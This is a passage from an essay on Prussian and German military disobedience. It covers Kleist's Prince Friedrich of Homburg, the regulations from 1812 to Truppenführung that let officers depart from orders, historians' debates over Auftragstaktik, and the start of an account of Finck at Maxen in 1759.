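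Beck resigned alone in August, without the other generals. At Hitler's wish he kept his resignation quiet, so it put no public pressure on anyone. By 1944 he had decided that resignation was not enough. On 20 July Stauffenberg tried to kill Hitler with a bomb, and he and Beck both died in Berlin that night after the coup failed. The justification for their attempt depended on the crimes of Hitler's government and the war he refused to end, since nobody could defend it as a guess at what Hitler would have wanted. Yorck had no comparable charge to make against Frederick William. One of Yorck's descendants, Peter Yorck von Wartenburg, was among the conspirators, but apart from Stahlberg's story, Fröhlich knows of no case in which any of them cited Tauroggen as an argument.

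## A play as a thought experiment: Kleist's Prince Friedrich of Homburg

In several of these cases, it is hard to find out what the superior ordered or how the officer answered. Heinrich von Kleist invented both for *Prinz Friedrich von Homburg* (2004 edition), a play about disobedience that he wrote in 1809 and 1810, about two years before Yorck signed at Tauroggen. The text includes the order, the warnings and the charge.

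The play takes place in 1675 at Fehrbellin, north-west of Berlin, where Frederick William, Elector of Brandenburg and ancestor of the Prussian kings, fought an invading Swedish army. The Prince of Homburg, who commands the Elector's cavalry, charges before he is supposed to and wins, but a court martial condemns him to death. The Elector, who loves him like a son, must decide whether to carry out the sentence.

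### The order and the charge

On the night before the battle, the exhausted Prince sleepwalks in the castle garden and winds himself a laurel wreath. The Elector takes it from him as a joke, hangs his gold chain round it, and gives it to his niece Natalie, who holds it up as they back away. The Prince calls her his bride and grabs at the wreath, but catches only her glove. He wakes and thinks he has dreamed the scene, but cannot explain the glove.

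Field Marshal Dörfling then dictates the battle plan, which aims to destroy the Swedish army completely by cutting it off from the bridgehead on the river Rhyn that covers its retreat. Colonel Hennings is to go round the Swedish left wing and get between the enemy and three bridges. He and Count Truchss will then drive the Swedes into a swamp. The Prince must keep the cavalry out of cannon range and stay where he is, however the battle turns, until the Swedish left has collapsed onto the right and the whole Swedish army is crowding towards the swamp. Even then he must wait for an officer from the Elector's staff to bring him an express order to attack. Dörfling explains that this is to prevent a misunderstanding from causing the attack to start too early.

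The plan therefore contains a checkpoint, where the person carrying it out must stop and obtain approval. It is also much better drafted than the order to occupy a hill in Spohn's problem, because it tells the Prince what the army is trying to achieve and why he has to wait. But the Prince is hardly listening. Natalie is in the room looking for her glove, and he has just realized whose it is. He mainly remembers that he will "then" have the fanfare blown. Before they leave, the Elector reminds him that he has recently thrown away two victories on the Rhine, and asks him to control himself.

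His distraction does not explain the charge, because he hears the order again. In the morning he asks his friend Count Hohenzollern what Dörfling said, and Hohenzollern tells him to hold the cavalry in the valley until an order comes. The Prince may be daydreaming again, but when the Swedish left begins to give way and he calls for the fanfare, old Colonel Kottwitz reminds him that they are to wait and asks another officer to read the order aloud. The Prince asks Kottwitz whether he has not yet received the order from his heart. One officer points out that Hennings has not reached the river. Another suggests taking the Prince's sword away, and the Prince arrests him. Kottwitz agrees to follow if the Prince takes responsibility, which he does.

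### What the charge cost

The cavalry breaks two Swedish lines, then runs into a fortified battery that cuts down so many riders that the Prince has to halt and regroup. He sees the Elector's white horse fall, believes the Elector is dead, and storms the battery in a rage. The Elector had just exchanged horses with his equerry, who died in his place. The Brandenburgers capture guns, flags and baggage, but many of the Swedes get away. A wounded officer who took part says that all of them would have been stopped from reaching home if the pursuit had not been held up at the bridgehead on the Rhyn, which Hennings was on his way to seize.

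The Elector later claims that Hennings would have burned the bridges within two hours, and that Wrangel, the Swedish commander, would then have lost his whole army in the ditches and mud. The Elector is biased toward his own plan, and Hennings might have failed. But Kottwitz, who argues with him about almost everything else, never denies that Hennings could have done it.

The charge fails Sonnenberger's test for departing from an order. The Elector would have given the same order if he had known what the Prince knew, because the Swedish left was only beginning to do what the plan predicted. The Prince also knows less than his commander. That morning he is surprised to find Hennings on the right wing and Truchss in the centre, where the plan had put them. Unlike the major in the bridge example, who leaves his post because the ammunition is going somewhere else, the Prince leaves his because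 he wants glory. Before the battle he promised to chase Fortune across the field until she poured out her blessings at his feet.

He is therefore a poor example of an officer who breaks an order to serve its purpose, since he damaged the purpose as well. He is more useful for asking whether success can excuse disobedience. He had no better information and showed no good judgement, so little can be said in defence of the charge except that he was devoted to the Elector and that it succeeded.

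### Kottwitz and the Elector

The Elector states his rule before he knows that it applies to the Prince, because Truchss has wrongly told him that a bad fall kept the Prince out of the battle. He declares that whoever led the cavalry out before Hennings could destroy the bridges deserves death. Even a victory ten times greater would not excuse the man, he says, because it came by chance, and the Elector has more battles to fight and wants the law obeyed. Then the Prince arrives with captured flags, and the Elector has an officer take the Prince's sword.

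Hohenzollern later suspects the Elector of a private motive, because Sweden has offered peace in return for Natalie's hand and she has promised herself to the Prince. That could explain why the Elector asks for the death sentence to sign when he could pardon the Prince, but not why he announced the rule while he thought the Prince was innocent.

Kottwitz brings the Elector a petition for the Prince, signed by a hundred noblemen. The Elector remarks that Kottwitz held a different opinion on the battlefield, and Kottwitz admits he was wrong then. He now says that the Swedes were sending help from their right wing to their left, and that if the Prince had waited they would have formed up again in the ravines. He has some evidence for this, since the officers on the hill saw three Swedish regiments set off. But when the Prince called for the fanfare, the Swedes were already hauling their guns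 out of the entrenchments, and he said nothing about reinforcements.

When the Elector replies that waiting would have destroyed Wrangel completely, Kottwitz says only a bungler would want the greatest possible victory. He argues that the army has driven Wrangel off and can finish him in a fortnight. The Elector asks what right Kottwitz has to expect that if anyone may seize the reins of his chariot. He wants to uphold the law because it will bring him many victories, and he does not want one that falls to him by accident.

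Kottwitz's best argument, which does not depend on this battle, is that a general's highest law is the country and the crown, not the letter of the ruler's will. He says an army that only obeys is like the sword lying dead in the Elector's belt. He thinks it short-sighted to remember one case in which feeling did harm and forget ten in which only feeling could have saved the day. A Bange Verlag study guide summarizes his view as a belief that war depends on the commitment of individuals who bear responsibility, and not only on following orders.

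Kottwitz and the Elector are both arguing about a policy for future battles, and they disagree about how often officers who act on their own will be right. Kottwitz's figure of ten to one is rhetoric, and he offers no examples. He also appeals to feeling rather than knowledge. A rule that let officers depart from an order whenever they knew something important that their commander did not would allow the major to march to the ford, but would not allow the Prince to charge. Kottwitz's principle would excuse any officer who was loyal and excited enough.

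Kottwitz ends by promising that he would do the same tomorrow. If the Elector then told him he had forfeited his head, he would answer that he had known it and say "here it is". This closely resembles the reply attributed to Seydlitz at Zorndorf, which Kleist may have known. Kottwitz is plainly sincere, but his head, like Seydlitz's, would not make up for a lost battle.

### Hohenzollern blames the Elector

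Hohenzollern argues that the Elector caused the offence himself. Without his joke in the garden, the Prince would not have had the glove to distract him and would have listened to his orders. Dörfling confirms that the Prince did not take in a word. The Elector retorts that Hohenzollern is then the guilty one, because Hohenzollern called the Elector into the garden.

The Elector's reply is a good joke but only a partial answer. Hohenzollern only showed him a sleepwalker, but the Elector chose to tease an exhausted general a few hours before a battle. A superior who helps cause a misunderstanding should bear some of the blame for it. The Elector seems to feel this, because he had not known about the glove and falls silent when he hears whose it was.

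But Hohenzollern breaks off his account where the Prince asks him, the next morning, what the order was. He leaves out his own answer and Kottwitz's reminder just before the charge. The joke explains why the Prince took poor notes, but not why he ignored the order when Kottwitz repeated it.

### The Prince judges his own case

In prison the Prince at first expects a pardon. He tells Hohenzollern that the law obliged the court to condemn him and that the Elector will now follow his heart. Then he sees his open grave by torchlight. He begs the Electress to save him and offers to give up his rank, his career and Natalie if he can live.

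Natalie pleads with the Elector to spare the Prince. She says the country is strong enough to survive an act of mercy, and that the law of war should rule, but so should kindness. The Elector asks whether the Prince also thinks it makes no difference to the country whether law or arbitrary will prevails. When she tells him that the Prince thinks only of survival, the Elector is astonished and writes to the Prince. He says he believed he was only doing his duty and had counted on the Prince's approval. If the Prince thinks the sentence unjust, he need only say so in two words, and the Elector will return his sword.

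No court could use this as a general procedure, because it would free a guilty man who lied and execute one who was honest. Natalie warns the Prince of this when she sees him hesitate. The Elector can try it only because he thinks he knows this man, and he is still taking a risk. If the Prince had written the two words, the Elector would have had to restore a general who thought he had done nothing wrong.

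The Prince starts to write a reply, tears up the page, and reads the letter again. He sees that the Elector has made him the judge, and he cannot call the sentence unjust. He tells Natalie that the Elector may act as he is allowed to, but that he himself must act as he should. Later he tells the officers that he wants to glorify the sacred law of war by freely choosing death. He calls defiance and arrogance more dangerous enemies than Wrangel.

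The Prince accepts that he broke the law and is ashamed to appear unworthy before a man who has treated him with respect, but he says nothing about the bridges and never shows that he understands what the order was for. This may be enough for the Elector, who wants obedience, but it would not be enough for an army that expected its officers to judge when an order had stopped serving its purpose.

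After guards lead the Prince away, the Elector asks the officers whether they would risk a fourth battle with the Prince. Kottwitz assures him that the Prince would not draw his sword without an order, even to save the Elector from ruin. The Elector tears up the death sentence. Kottwitz argued for the opposite a few minutes earlier, and few commanders would want an officer who behaved as he promises. Frederick II, for example, blamed General Marschall at Zorndorf for sitting on his horse and waiting.

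### Should the victory have excused him?

If the Swedish battery had fired a little more accurately, the cavalry might not have rallied. The Prince would have made the same decision with the same knowledge, but a hundred noblemen would probably not have signed a petition for him. If victory excuses disobedience, an officer's guilt depends partly on how well the enemy's gunners shoot. Ambitious officers, who usually expect to win, would also learn that they may disobey an order whenever they expect victory.

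A commander often cannot tell what his officer saw, so success is some evidence that the officer judged well. But one victory is weak evidence, especially for the Prince, who had already lost two through rashness. The major who marches to the ford has a better defence, because he can point to the flood and the enemy cavalry, and he should be able to use that defence even if he arrives too late. The Prince should not escape judgement just because he succeeded.

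The Elector pardons the Prince without excusing him. He never says that the cavalry charge was lawful or that the court made a mistake. He gives up the punishment because the Prince has accepted the verdict and still has the officers' trust. He can therefore spare a valuable general without telling the others that they may attack without orders. But they may start to rely on pardons, as the Prince did in prison. The Elector keeps his decision from the Prince until the last moment, so the Prince believes he is about to die. That can work only once, because the next officer will know how this case ended.

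The Elector is also less consistent than he sounds. Kottwitz knew the order and rode in the charge, yet nobody tries him. Natalie commits an offence too when she orders Kottwitz's regiment into the town in the Elector's name, to strengthen the petition. The Elector reads the order, pauses, and covers for her by welcoming Kottwitz. One can defend his leniency toward Kottwitz because Kottwitz was following his immediate commander, and toward Natalie because her order did no harm. But the second defence relies on the outcome, which the Elector refused to accept as an excuse for the Prince.

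Kleist's play is a good way to test a rule for this sort of inconsistency, because it brings several acts of disobedience before one judge, whose answers readers can compare. Readers cannot use it to check Kottwitz's figure of ten to one or to learn how real officers behaved, because Kleist decided who would obey and who would win.

### Fehrbellin in 1675

The real prince was 42, had an artificial leg, and was married to his second wife. He had served as a general for Sweden before he fought for Brandenburg. The Elector had hurried home from the war against France, leaving much of his infantry behind, and caught the Swedes in marshy country. Hennings, a real colonel, led parties that blocked the ways out. On 18 June (28 June in the modern calendar), Wrangel had to fight in front of a broken bridge. He had about 7,000 men and 28 guns, and the Brandenburgers had 6,000 or 7,000 men and 13 guns.

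Wrangel failed to occupy some low hills beside his army, and the Elector put his guns there. The Swedes attacked the hills several times, and the Brandenburg cavalry drove them back. The Elector then pressed the Swedish right until its cavalry fled, and the prince led his horsemen against the infantry this left exposed. But the Swedes held on long enough for their engineers to repair the bridge, and much of the army crossed before dark. Kleist kept this escape in his play but made his hero responsible for it.

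Kleist took the disobedience from Frederick II's history of his own dynasty, which is in the first volume of the *Œuvres de Frédéric le Grand*. In Frederick's version, the prince attacks rashly on his own impulse, and the Elector forgives him after the victory. The Elector tells him that he deserves to die by strict military law, but that it would be wrong to spoil so happy a day by shedding the blood of a man who helped to win it. There is no court martial and no open grave. Frederick's Elector lets success excuse the offence almost at once, which Kleist's Elector refuses to do. Yet in the same chapter Frederick complains that most people idolize the "successful temerity of the ambitious", though he was thinking of conquerors rather than cavalry generals.

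Historians accept that the prince fought at Fehrbellin and played an important part in the victory, but they generally regard his disobedience as a legend. Frederick wrote his account some seventy years after the battle, roughly as long after the event as the younger Marwitz wrote about his uncle and Hubertusburg. Fehrbellin often comes first in lists of Prussian disobedience, including Muth's, but it is one of the weakest cases.

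### The ending and the court

In the last scene, an officer leads the Prince blindfolded into the garden where he had walked in his sleep. Natalie crowns him with the wreath and hangs the chain round his neck, and he faints. Cannon fire wakes him. He asks whether it is a dream, and Kottwitz answers, "A dream, what else?"

Many readers see the play as the story of the Prince's education, in which the Elector teaches him to respect the law and he can have everything he wanted once he has made it his own. The dialogue supports this reading well. After the Prince accepts the sentence, the Elector calls him "young hero" and "my son", and speaks of the "school of these days". Martin Swales finds the happy ending cruel, because the Prince works hard to accept death and then discovers that nobody needs his courage. Other readers stress the dream. In the first scene the Elector tells the sleepwalking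 Prince that nobody wins such things in dreams, yet the Prince gets exactly what he dreamed of. He says almost nothing after the pardon, so we cannot know whether he has learned a lesson that will last until the next battle.

Readers also disagree about whether the Elector meant to pardon the Prince all along. Immediately after reading the Prince's answer, and before hearing Kottwitz, he sends for the death sentence and the Swedish envoy's passport. This suggests that he has already decided to spare the Prince and break off the marriage talks. But the envoy would have needed a passport whatever the answer was, and the Elector then tells Kottwitz that his squadrons will pay the Prince their last honours in the morning. He could be testing Kottwitz or still be undecided.

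In 1810, the Prussian court had recent experience of disobedient officers. Prince Louis Ferdinand had attacked the French without permission at Saalfeld in 1806, lost the battle and been killed. Major von Schill had led an unauthorized campaign against them in 1809. Both became popular heroes although they had failed, so the public evidently excused officers for their motives as well as for their victories. The king was trying not to provoke Napoleon, and a play that ended with a shout of "Into the dust with all enemies of Brandenburg!" could have made that harder.

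Kleist dedicated the play to Princess Marianne, the king's sister-in-law and a descendant of the real prince. She thought it insulted her family and opposed its performance. In June 1811 Kleist offered it to his publisher as a patriotic drama but got no answer, and he killed himself that November. A Vienna theatre finally staged a shortened version in 1821, but dropped it after four performances when Archduke Karl objected. A Berlin theatre also staged it with cuts, in 1828, and Frederick William III banned it after the third performance. The scene in which the Prince, a Prussian general, begs for his life offended people at least as much as his disobedience did. Bismarck later called him a weak reed because of it. For decades theatres left the scene out, so audiences saw him accept death without first seeing how much he feared it.

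## Regulations and manuals: choosing the method and departing from the order

In Kleist's play, Kottwitz tells the Elector that an army should do more than obey, but he offers no rule for deciding when. The Prussian army took most of a century to write such a rule into its regulations. Sonnenberger translates the main passages of those regulations.

The freedom to choose the method started with skirmishers, who fought in loose order ahead of the line. General Yorck largely wrote the infantry drill regulations of 1812, the year of Tauroggen. They describe the skirmisher as a soldier who is usually on his own and needs judgement, cunning and self-confidence as well as a good aim. He could choose his own cover and target. In 1847 the army issued regulations that were nearly twice as long and had more mechanical formations, but it kept the chapter on skirmishing.

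In an 1858 order on training, the Prince Regent complained that superiors who stepped in too early took away their subordinates' pleasure in the service and kept them from learning independence. According to Stahel, officers later called the order the "Magna Charta of Independence", but the passage he quotes only restrains superiors and does not invite anyone to disobey.

### Moltke's instructions of 1869

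Moltke's *Instructions for Large Unit Commanders* were for generals commanding a division or more. Junior General Staff officers drafted them, and Moltke rewrote some chapters heavily before they went to the king. Vandergriff (2018), in *How the Germans Defined Auftragstaktik*, quotes their best-known advice, that "one does well to order no more than is absolutely necessary". The higher the commander, the shorter and more general his orders should be, and each level below adds the detail it needs.

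Moltke had held this view since at least 1858. In his article for The Strategy Bridge, Muth writes that the amount of paper used for orders in the General Staff's war games that year appalled Moltke. Moltke said then that an order should contain only what the subordinate cannot work out for himself. This rule applies to superiors, and it prevents disobedience by giving subordinates fewer instructions to disobey.

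The 1869 instructions also warn generals that they will often have no orders and must then act on their own understanding of what their superior intends. A general without orders isn't disobeying anybody. The instructions cover the choice of method and the absence of orders, but they do not tell a general to act against an order he has received.

Moltke was also willing to restrict his commanders' freedom. In August 1870 General Steinmetz, who commanded the First Army, was supposed to strike the flank and rear of the French while the Second Army held them in front. Instead, he advanced straight toward them at Spicheren and blocked the roads that Moltke had assigned to the Second Army. Moltke then gave him direct orders rather than general directives. Steinmetz later tried to protect his independence by hiding the location of his headquarters.

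### The infantry regulations of 1888 and 1906

The regulations of 1888 extended the same approach to battalions and companies. A battalion commander was to fight by giving each company a mission and leaving the method to its captain. He could intervene in a company's platoons only if an obvious misunderstanding or mistake risked taking the battle in an unintended direction. In his foreword, Wilhelm II threatened to retire officers who narrowed this freedom. Superiors were to punish breaches of the rules for drill and parade, but only to instruct anyone who misunderstood the part about battle. This leniency protected only the choice of method.

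The regulations of 1906 went further, but cautiously. They state that events easily overtake orders from the rear, and that an independent decision is often the only timely one. Lower units must still solve the tactical problem as the higher commander intended. A leader's foremost quality is *Verantwortungsfreudigkeit* (willingness to take responsibility), but he misunderstands it if he makes arbitrary decisions without regard to the whole, or substitutes a know-it-all attitude for obedience. These warnings precede the duty "not to obey" an order that events have overtaken. The passage ends by telling leaders that inaction and neglect are more serious faults than choosing the wrong action.

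*Verantwortungsfreudigkeit* is hard to translate. Sonnenberger translates it as "willingness to take responsibility", while POGO's *How to Develop for Mission Command* (2017) translates the same phrase in a later manual as "the joy of taking responsibility", which is closer to the German. Critics feared that an officer who found joy in responsibility might seek it out instead of just accepting it when it came to him.

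General von Bülow accepted the new dispersed formations but not *Auftragstaktik*, according to *Infantry Doctrine*, a history of the German manuals. It describes the 1906 manual as a revision of the previous one, with lessons from the Boer War and the Japanese campaign in Manchuria. In 1907 Spohn, as translated in *The Tactical Notebook*, praised the rule that higher commanders should give no more orders than necessary. But he asked whether all of them followed it, and suspected that some did not trust their subordinates' abilities.

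### From 1921 to *Truppenführung*

After the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, the army's 1921 manual repeated the praise of responsibility almost word for word but left out the warning against arbitrariness. Sonnenberger suggests that officers in the First World War had abused their independence less than those of 1870, perhaps because they were more professional or had better communications. This is only a guess, and the army restored the warning in 1933.

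It did so in *Truppenführung* ("Troop Leadership"), the manual with which Germany entered the Second World War. The Command and General Staff School's *Truppenführung. Troop leading* (1936), an American translation, dates the manual to 17 October 1933 and adds that it was secret until November 1935. Ludwig Beck, one of the three generals responsible for the manual, later appealed to conscience, but the manual gives only military reasons for departing from a mission.

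It states that the subordinate must not lose sight of the objective. If events make his mission obsolete, he must make a new decision that takes account of them. Whoever changes a mission or fails to carry it out must report this and takes "sole responsibility for the results", and he must always act within the framework of the whole. The 1906 regulations allowed for altering the execution of orders, while the texts of 1921 and 1933 refer to altering the mission itself. If the translation preserves the difference, this is a larger step.

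*Truppenführung* also tells a leader to give his subordinates freedom as long as it does not endanger his intent, but never to leave them decisions for which he himself is responsible. By that standard, Yorck was not the only one at fault in 1812, because Frederick William III had left him a decision that was the king's responsibility.

### Holding a bridge until noon

Suppose the major in the bridge example has a simpler order. At dawn the colonel tells him to hold the bridge until noon so that the regiment's rearguard can cross. The colonel then marches the rest of the regiment to a village three miles south.

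The major might put his guns on the south bank and a company in the mill. The colonel's order mentions neither, so this is a choice of method, which every text from 1869 onwards allows. But if the colonel had written "with your guns on the north bank", putting them on the south bank would be a departure from the order. The more details a superior specifies, the more sensible adjustments count as disobedience.

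Now suppose the last of the rearguard crosses at ten. There is no enemy near the bridge, but the major hears heavy firing from the village. He sends a rider to the colonel, leaves a few men to watch the bridge, and marches towards the guns. The colonel told him to hold the bridge until noon, so he has departed from the order. The 1888 regulations would not clearly cover him, because they gave him freedom over how he held the bridge, not how long. The 1906 regulations would cover him, because events have made the order out of date.

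He could also hear the same firing and stay at the bridge until noon because the colonel said noon. No court would convict him, but under the 1906 text inaction is worse than a mistaken choice. In his defense, the colonel may have had a second reason for choosing noon that he didn't mention, such as another regiment needing the bridge at half past eleven. An officer can judge an order by its purpose only if someone has told him the whole purpose.

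Finally, suppose that at ten the rearguard is still on the road, and the major notices a lightly guarded enemy baggage train across the river. He takes his battalion over and captures it. The move is bold and gains forty wagons, but it leaves the bridge open to any enemy who arrives before the rearguard does. Nothing has happened to make his order obsolete, so his departure from it counts as arbitrary under the regulations. The Prince of Homburg does the same in Kleist's play, and Steinmetz did roughly the same at Spicheren.

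### The conditions for departure

Writers on *Auftragstaktik* usually list five conditions for an officer to depart from an order. The comparison starts in 1906 because the texts of 1869 and 1888 contain little about departure. The table shows the requirements in Sonnenberger's translated passages.

| Condition | 1906 | 1921 | 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The situation has changed | Yes, or the superior could not see enough of it | Yes | Yes |
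| The superior cannot be asked in time | Implied | Not stated | Not stated |
| The act serves the larger aim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The officer reports the change | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
| The officer bears the consequences | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 1906 regulations are the broadest about when an officer may depart from an order. They cover a changed situation and also an order that was wrong from the start because the superior could not see the ground. The usual defence of Seydlitz at Zorndorf rests on the second case. The later passages mention only events that have made the mission out of date.

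The older manuals hardly mention the condition that the officer cannot reach his superior in time, though Sonnenberger includes it in his account of present-day German doctrine. Their writers may have taken it for granted. According to *The Auftragstaktik Problem*, a study of the 1914 campaign, German telephone lines had reached only the Luxembourg border by 3 September, and the two most important armies on the right wing had unreliable radio contact with each other. Their corps at first had no link to army headquarters. Spohn had advised officers, in The Tactical Notebook's *Commander's Intent*, to write every order as if a messenger with a correction would never get through.

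The omission mattered once units had radios. An officer in 1942 who could have called his division but preferred not to might still satisfy the wording of *Truppenführung* by reporting afterwards. The duty to report partly makes up for this, since a superior who hears quickly can still reverse the decision. A wartime training text for squad leaders on the website Lone Sentry requires a leader who makes his own decision to have good reasons, send word instantly, and tell the neighbouring units. The last requirement is sensible, but the general manuals lack it. If General Kanitz had told Manteuffel at Zorndorf that he was moving away to the right, Manteuffel would at least have known that nobody was behind him.

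Sonnenberger thinks the army included the reporting rule in 1933 because radio had made reporting easier. Radio may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because the rule already existed in 1906.

All three texts make the officer responsible, but the translated passages don't state the consequences for him. They don't guarantee that he will be excused if he succeeds, or if he fails after judging well. They also state that doing nothing is worse than choosing wrongly. This makes every choice risky for him, including inaction, which is the safe choice in most armies.

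### The prince, the major and a saying of Moltke's

In the best-known version of a story about Prince Friedrich Karl, the prince reprimands a major for a blunder. The major protests that he was obeying an order. The prince answers that the king made him a major because he ought to know when not to obey.

Friedrich Karl told a story like this in an essay of 1860, which Stahel quotes from Leistenschneider's study of *Auftragstaktik*, but its only characters are an unnamed general and an unnamed staff officer. The major probably comes from a problem of translation. In German a *Stabsoffizier* is an officer of a major's rank or above, whether or not he works on a staff, so "staff officer" and "major" may be two translations of the same word. The prince was probably added to the scene because his was the only name connected with the story, and a rebuke from a prince makes a better anecdote than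 one from someone unnamed.

The essay's date rules out any version set in the wars of 1866 or 1870. If the exchange took place, it was before the victories that made Prussian officers' independence famous.

The saying attributed to Moltke, that obedience is a principle but the man stands above the principle, is even less well sourced. It has not been traced to his orders, letters or speeches. Stahel does not quote it, and on Moltke's attitude to independence refers readers to Walter Görlitz's history of the General Staff, published more than half a century after Moltke's death.

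Moltke could have made the remark over dinner, but it does not match what he published. The regulations let a subordinate depart from the wording of an order to serve his superior's purpose, but they do not put him above obedience. Steinmetz could have used the saying to defend his march on Spicheren, but the direct orders Moltke then sent him do not suggest that it would have helped.

### What officers did with the rules

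The General Staff published its own examples to go with Moltke's essays. In February 1864 Friedrich Karl, then commanding a corps against Denmark, had to secure a narrow stretch of land near the river Schlei. He had done it by nine in the morning, so he attacked the river crossing at Missunde, which was planned for later. The attack failed and cost nearly 200 men. Moltke had written several papers arguing that a crossing there would be very difficult. The General Staff nevertheless praised the prince's judgement and enterprise.

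Its example from Königgrätz is General Constantin von Alvensleben, who marched toward the sound of the guns without waiting for orders and arrived around noon, when the Prussians in the Swiepwald forest were close to defeat. General von Bonin waited for orders, and his leading troops did not arrive until half past four. Alvensleben received the Pour le Mérite. Sonnenberger, who tells the story, is his descendant.

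These cases are good evidence of what the General Staff wanted officers to admire, but weaker evidence of how it treated failure, since the man it forgave at Missunde was the king's nephew. By 1906 its historians had become more cautious. Hugo von Freytag-Loringhoven, who wrote the official commentary on the new regulations, warned against initiative that went too far and told subordinates never to lose sight of the common purpose.

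Historians disagree about ordinary practice, partly because they have studied different things. Leistenschneider, who worked mainly on the argument within the army before 1914, found a long quarrel in print between supporters of independence and the "normal tacticians", such as General von Scherff, who wanted fixed procedures for everyone. The tacticians' position was reasonable, because an infantry attack under modern rifle fire needs many units to do the right thing at the same time, and it was not obvious how they would do so if every captain made his own decisions. In Leistenschneider's account, the argument ended only after the Boer and Russo-Japanese wars.

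Sigg (2014), in *Der Unterführer als Feldherr im Taschenformat* (roughly, "The Junior Leader as a Pocket-Sized General"), compared the doctrine with what units did between 1869 and 1945 and closely studied three divisions in the Second World War. He found that strict control mattered much more than earlier writers had thought, and that a junior leader's freedom depended heavily on his commander. According to Stahel's summary, leaders at the lower levels took little independent action, because radio and commanders who led from the front left little need for it. Senior generals, however, regularly went beyond their orders, and sometimes against the intent of those orders, out of ambition, rivalry and overconfidence.

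Stahel adds that generals in that war sometimes pursued their own plans and claimed to be following orders "to destroy the enemy". This is a serious problem for the condition that a departure must serve the larger aim, because almost anything serves an aim that is broad enough.

Sonnenberger, by contrast, thinks there are countless accounts of junior German leaders using their initiative in the same war. He cites a mountain infantry sergeant in the Caucasus in 1942 whose platoon was supposed to guard its battalion's flank. When the battalion's attack stalled, the sergeant departed from that mission, went round the Soviet position and attacked it from behind. Sonnenberger also cites Sergeant Wenzel, who took command during the glider attack on the Belgian fort of Eben-Emael in 1940 because neither lieutenant was there. Wenzel showed initiative but kept to the existing plan.

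Sigg's evidence is better for judging how common departures were, because a collection of exploits can't show how often sergeants stayed where they were. But three divisions are a small sample, and Stahel notes that they were mostly defending on the Eastern Front in 1942 and 1943. Junior leaders may have had more opportunities when the army was attacking, as in France in 1940.

Martin Samuels is more favourable to the German system. In *Command or Control?*, a comparison of the British and German armies from 1888 to 1918, he argues against revisionist historians that a superior tactical philosophy explains German success in battle. The book has chapters on the fighting at Thiepval on 1 July 1916 and at St Quentin on 21 March 1918. Both days went well for the Germans, so these examples slightly favour their system. His claim is still compatible with Sigg's, because German captains could have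 had more freedom than British ones and still have used it less than the manuals suggest. His later book, *Piercing the fog of war* (2019), takes the comparison up to 1940.

Practice could change quickly even while the regulations stayed the same. According to a Task & Purpose account of the First World War, the German high command was centralized under General von Falkenhayn until August 1916. Hindenburg and Ludendorff then relaxed control, and Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria remembered having "a free hand" on the Somme. Before the battle ended, Ludendorff had begun to intervene even in minor tactical decisions. A captain's freedom in 1916 seems to have depended more on who ran headquarters than on the regulations of 1906.

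Muth is the most enthusiastic of these historians. He has studied how the German and American armies selected and educated their officers, and he also uses American intelligence reports from the Second World War. In one, an American regiment with heavy artillery and air support needs three days to take a position from an understrength German battalion assembled from three broken units. The battalion's commander was a 22-year-old lieutenant who had taken over two days earlier, after all his superiors had been killed. The report shows how well a junior officer could lead, but he was presumably following orders by holding the position.

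In *Det alla officerare borde känna till om uppdragstaktik*, Ångström (2025) reviews a Swedish translation of Sigg and calls Auftragstaktik surprisingly weakly supported for a concept so widely admired. He thinks we still don't know how far the German forces practised it in the 1930s and 1940s. That seems right for departures from orders, as opposed to latitude in method.

### An old custom or a new practice?

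Robert Citino, an American historian of the German army, describes *Auftragstaktik* as an unbroken tradition from the seventeenth century to 1945. Stahel and Leistenschneider reject this. Muth (2011) credits the idea to Frederick the Great, who complained after several battles that his experienced regimental commanders wasted time asking for orders instead of acting on their own. But if Frederick had to complain repeatedly, his officers cannot have had the custom. His complaints, like his anger at General Marschall after Zorndorf, show only that a Prussian king sometimes wanted them to act independently.

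In 1870, Prussian officers still needed persuading to act without orders. On the eve of the battle of Gravelotte, General von Goeben wrote that people often said "No step [forward] without an order!", while he kept telling his generals to act independently. Muth himself writes that Prussian officers discussed the idea for thirty years before Moltke and his pupils pushed it through from the top, which suggests that the army had not always worked this way.

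The name also came late. Rickard notes in *Doctrine du commandement avancé allemand pendant la Seconde Guerre mondiale* that it does not appear even in *Truppenführung*. The usual phrase was "independence of junior leaders".

The best evidence that the tradition is older than the order of 1858 is Friedrich Karl's essay. He wrote it only two years after the order, very little time for an army to change its habits, and he describes Prussian officers as already independent. The general who rebuked the staff officer, if he existed, may also have done so before the order. So some senior officers probably held this view before any regulation included it.

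Some officers had shared this opinion, but a written duty for all of them was new in 1906, and the practice around it had developed within about fifty years. Seydlitz, Homburg and Yorck were attractive precedents, but the more immediate causes of the regulations were larger armies and longer-range rifles. Frederick seldom had more than about 40,000 of his own men in a battle, and he could hope to direct most of them from a hill. Moltke could not have supervised all his men even if he had wanted to, because he had several armies spread over many miles and their infantry had to scatter to survive enemy fire.

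## Courts and inquiries: what happened to the officers afterwards

The regulations of 1906 did not specify what would happen to an officer who departed from an order, and the courts did not rule consistently either. One of the harshest verdicts of Frederick II's reign was against a general who had obeyed his orders.

### Finck at Maxen

In November 1759 Frederick wanted the Austrians out of Saxony. He had lost badly at Kunersdorf in August and hoped for peace talks, in which holding Saxony would have helped him. Field Marshal Daun's Austrians were near Dresden with little fodder left, the Elbe was frozen, and the king expected them to withdraw to Bohemia soon. To hurry them, he sent Lieutenant-General Friedrich August von Finck with about 14,000 men to Maxen, nearly 30 kilometres away in the Austrian rear.

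Von Salisch's *Zwei „unerhörte Exempel“* describes Finck as a gifted and humane officer with a reputation for following orders to the letter. On 13 November he asked Frederick to explain the mission more fully. By Finck's account, the king received him very ungraciously and sent him away. In Carlyle's English, Frederick told him, "You know I can't stand having difficulties raised; manage to do it!"

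Finck is the only source for this conversation, and he described it while defending himself. But the king's surviving letters show how closely he was directing Finck from a distance. On 15 November he told Finck to attack anything with a weak escort and to let strong forces pass. He then criticized Finck for spreading out his troops, and on the 18th told him to gather them all in one place. Finck therefore had to call in the detachments guarding his line of retreat. That evening the king wrote that Finck would clash with one of two enemy corps, but added that he did not expect a general battle, which "would not be good".

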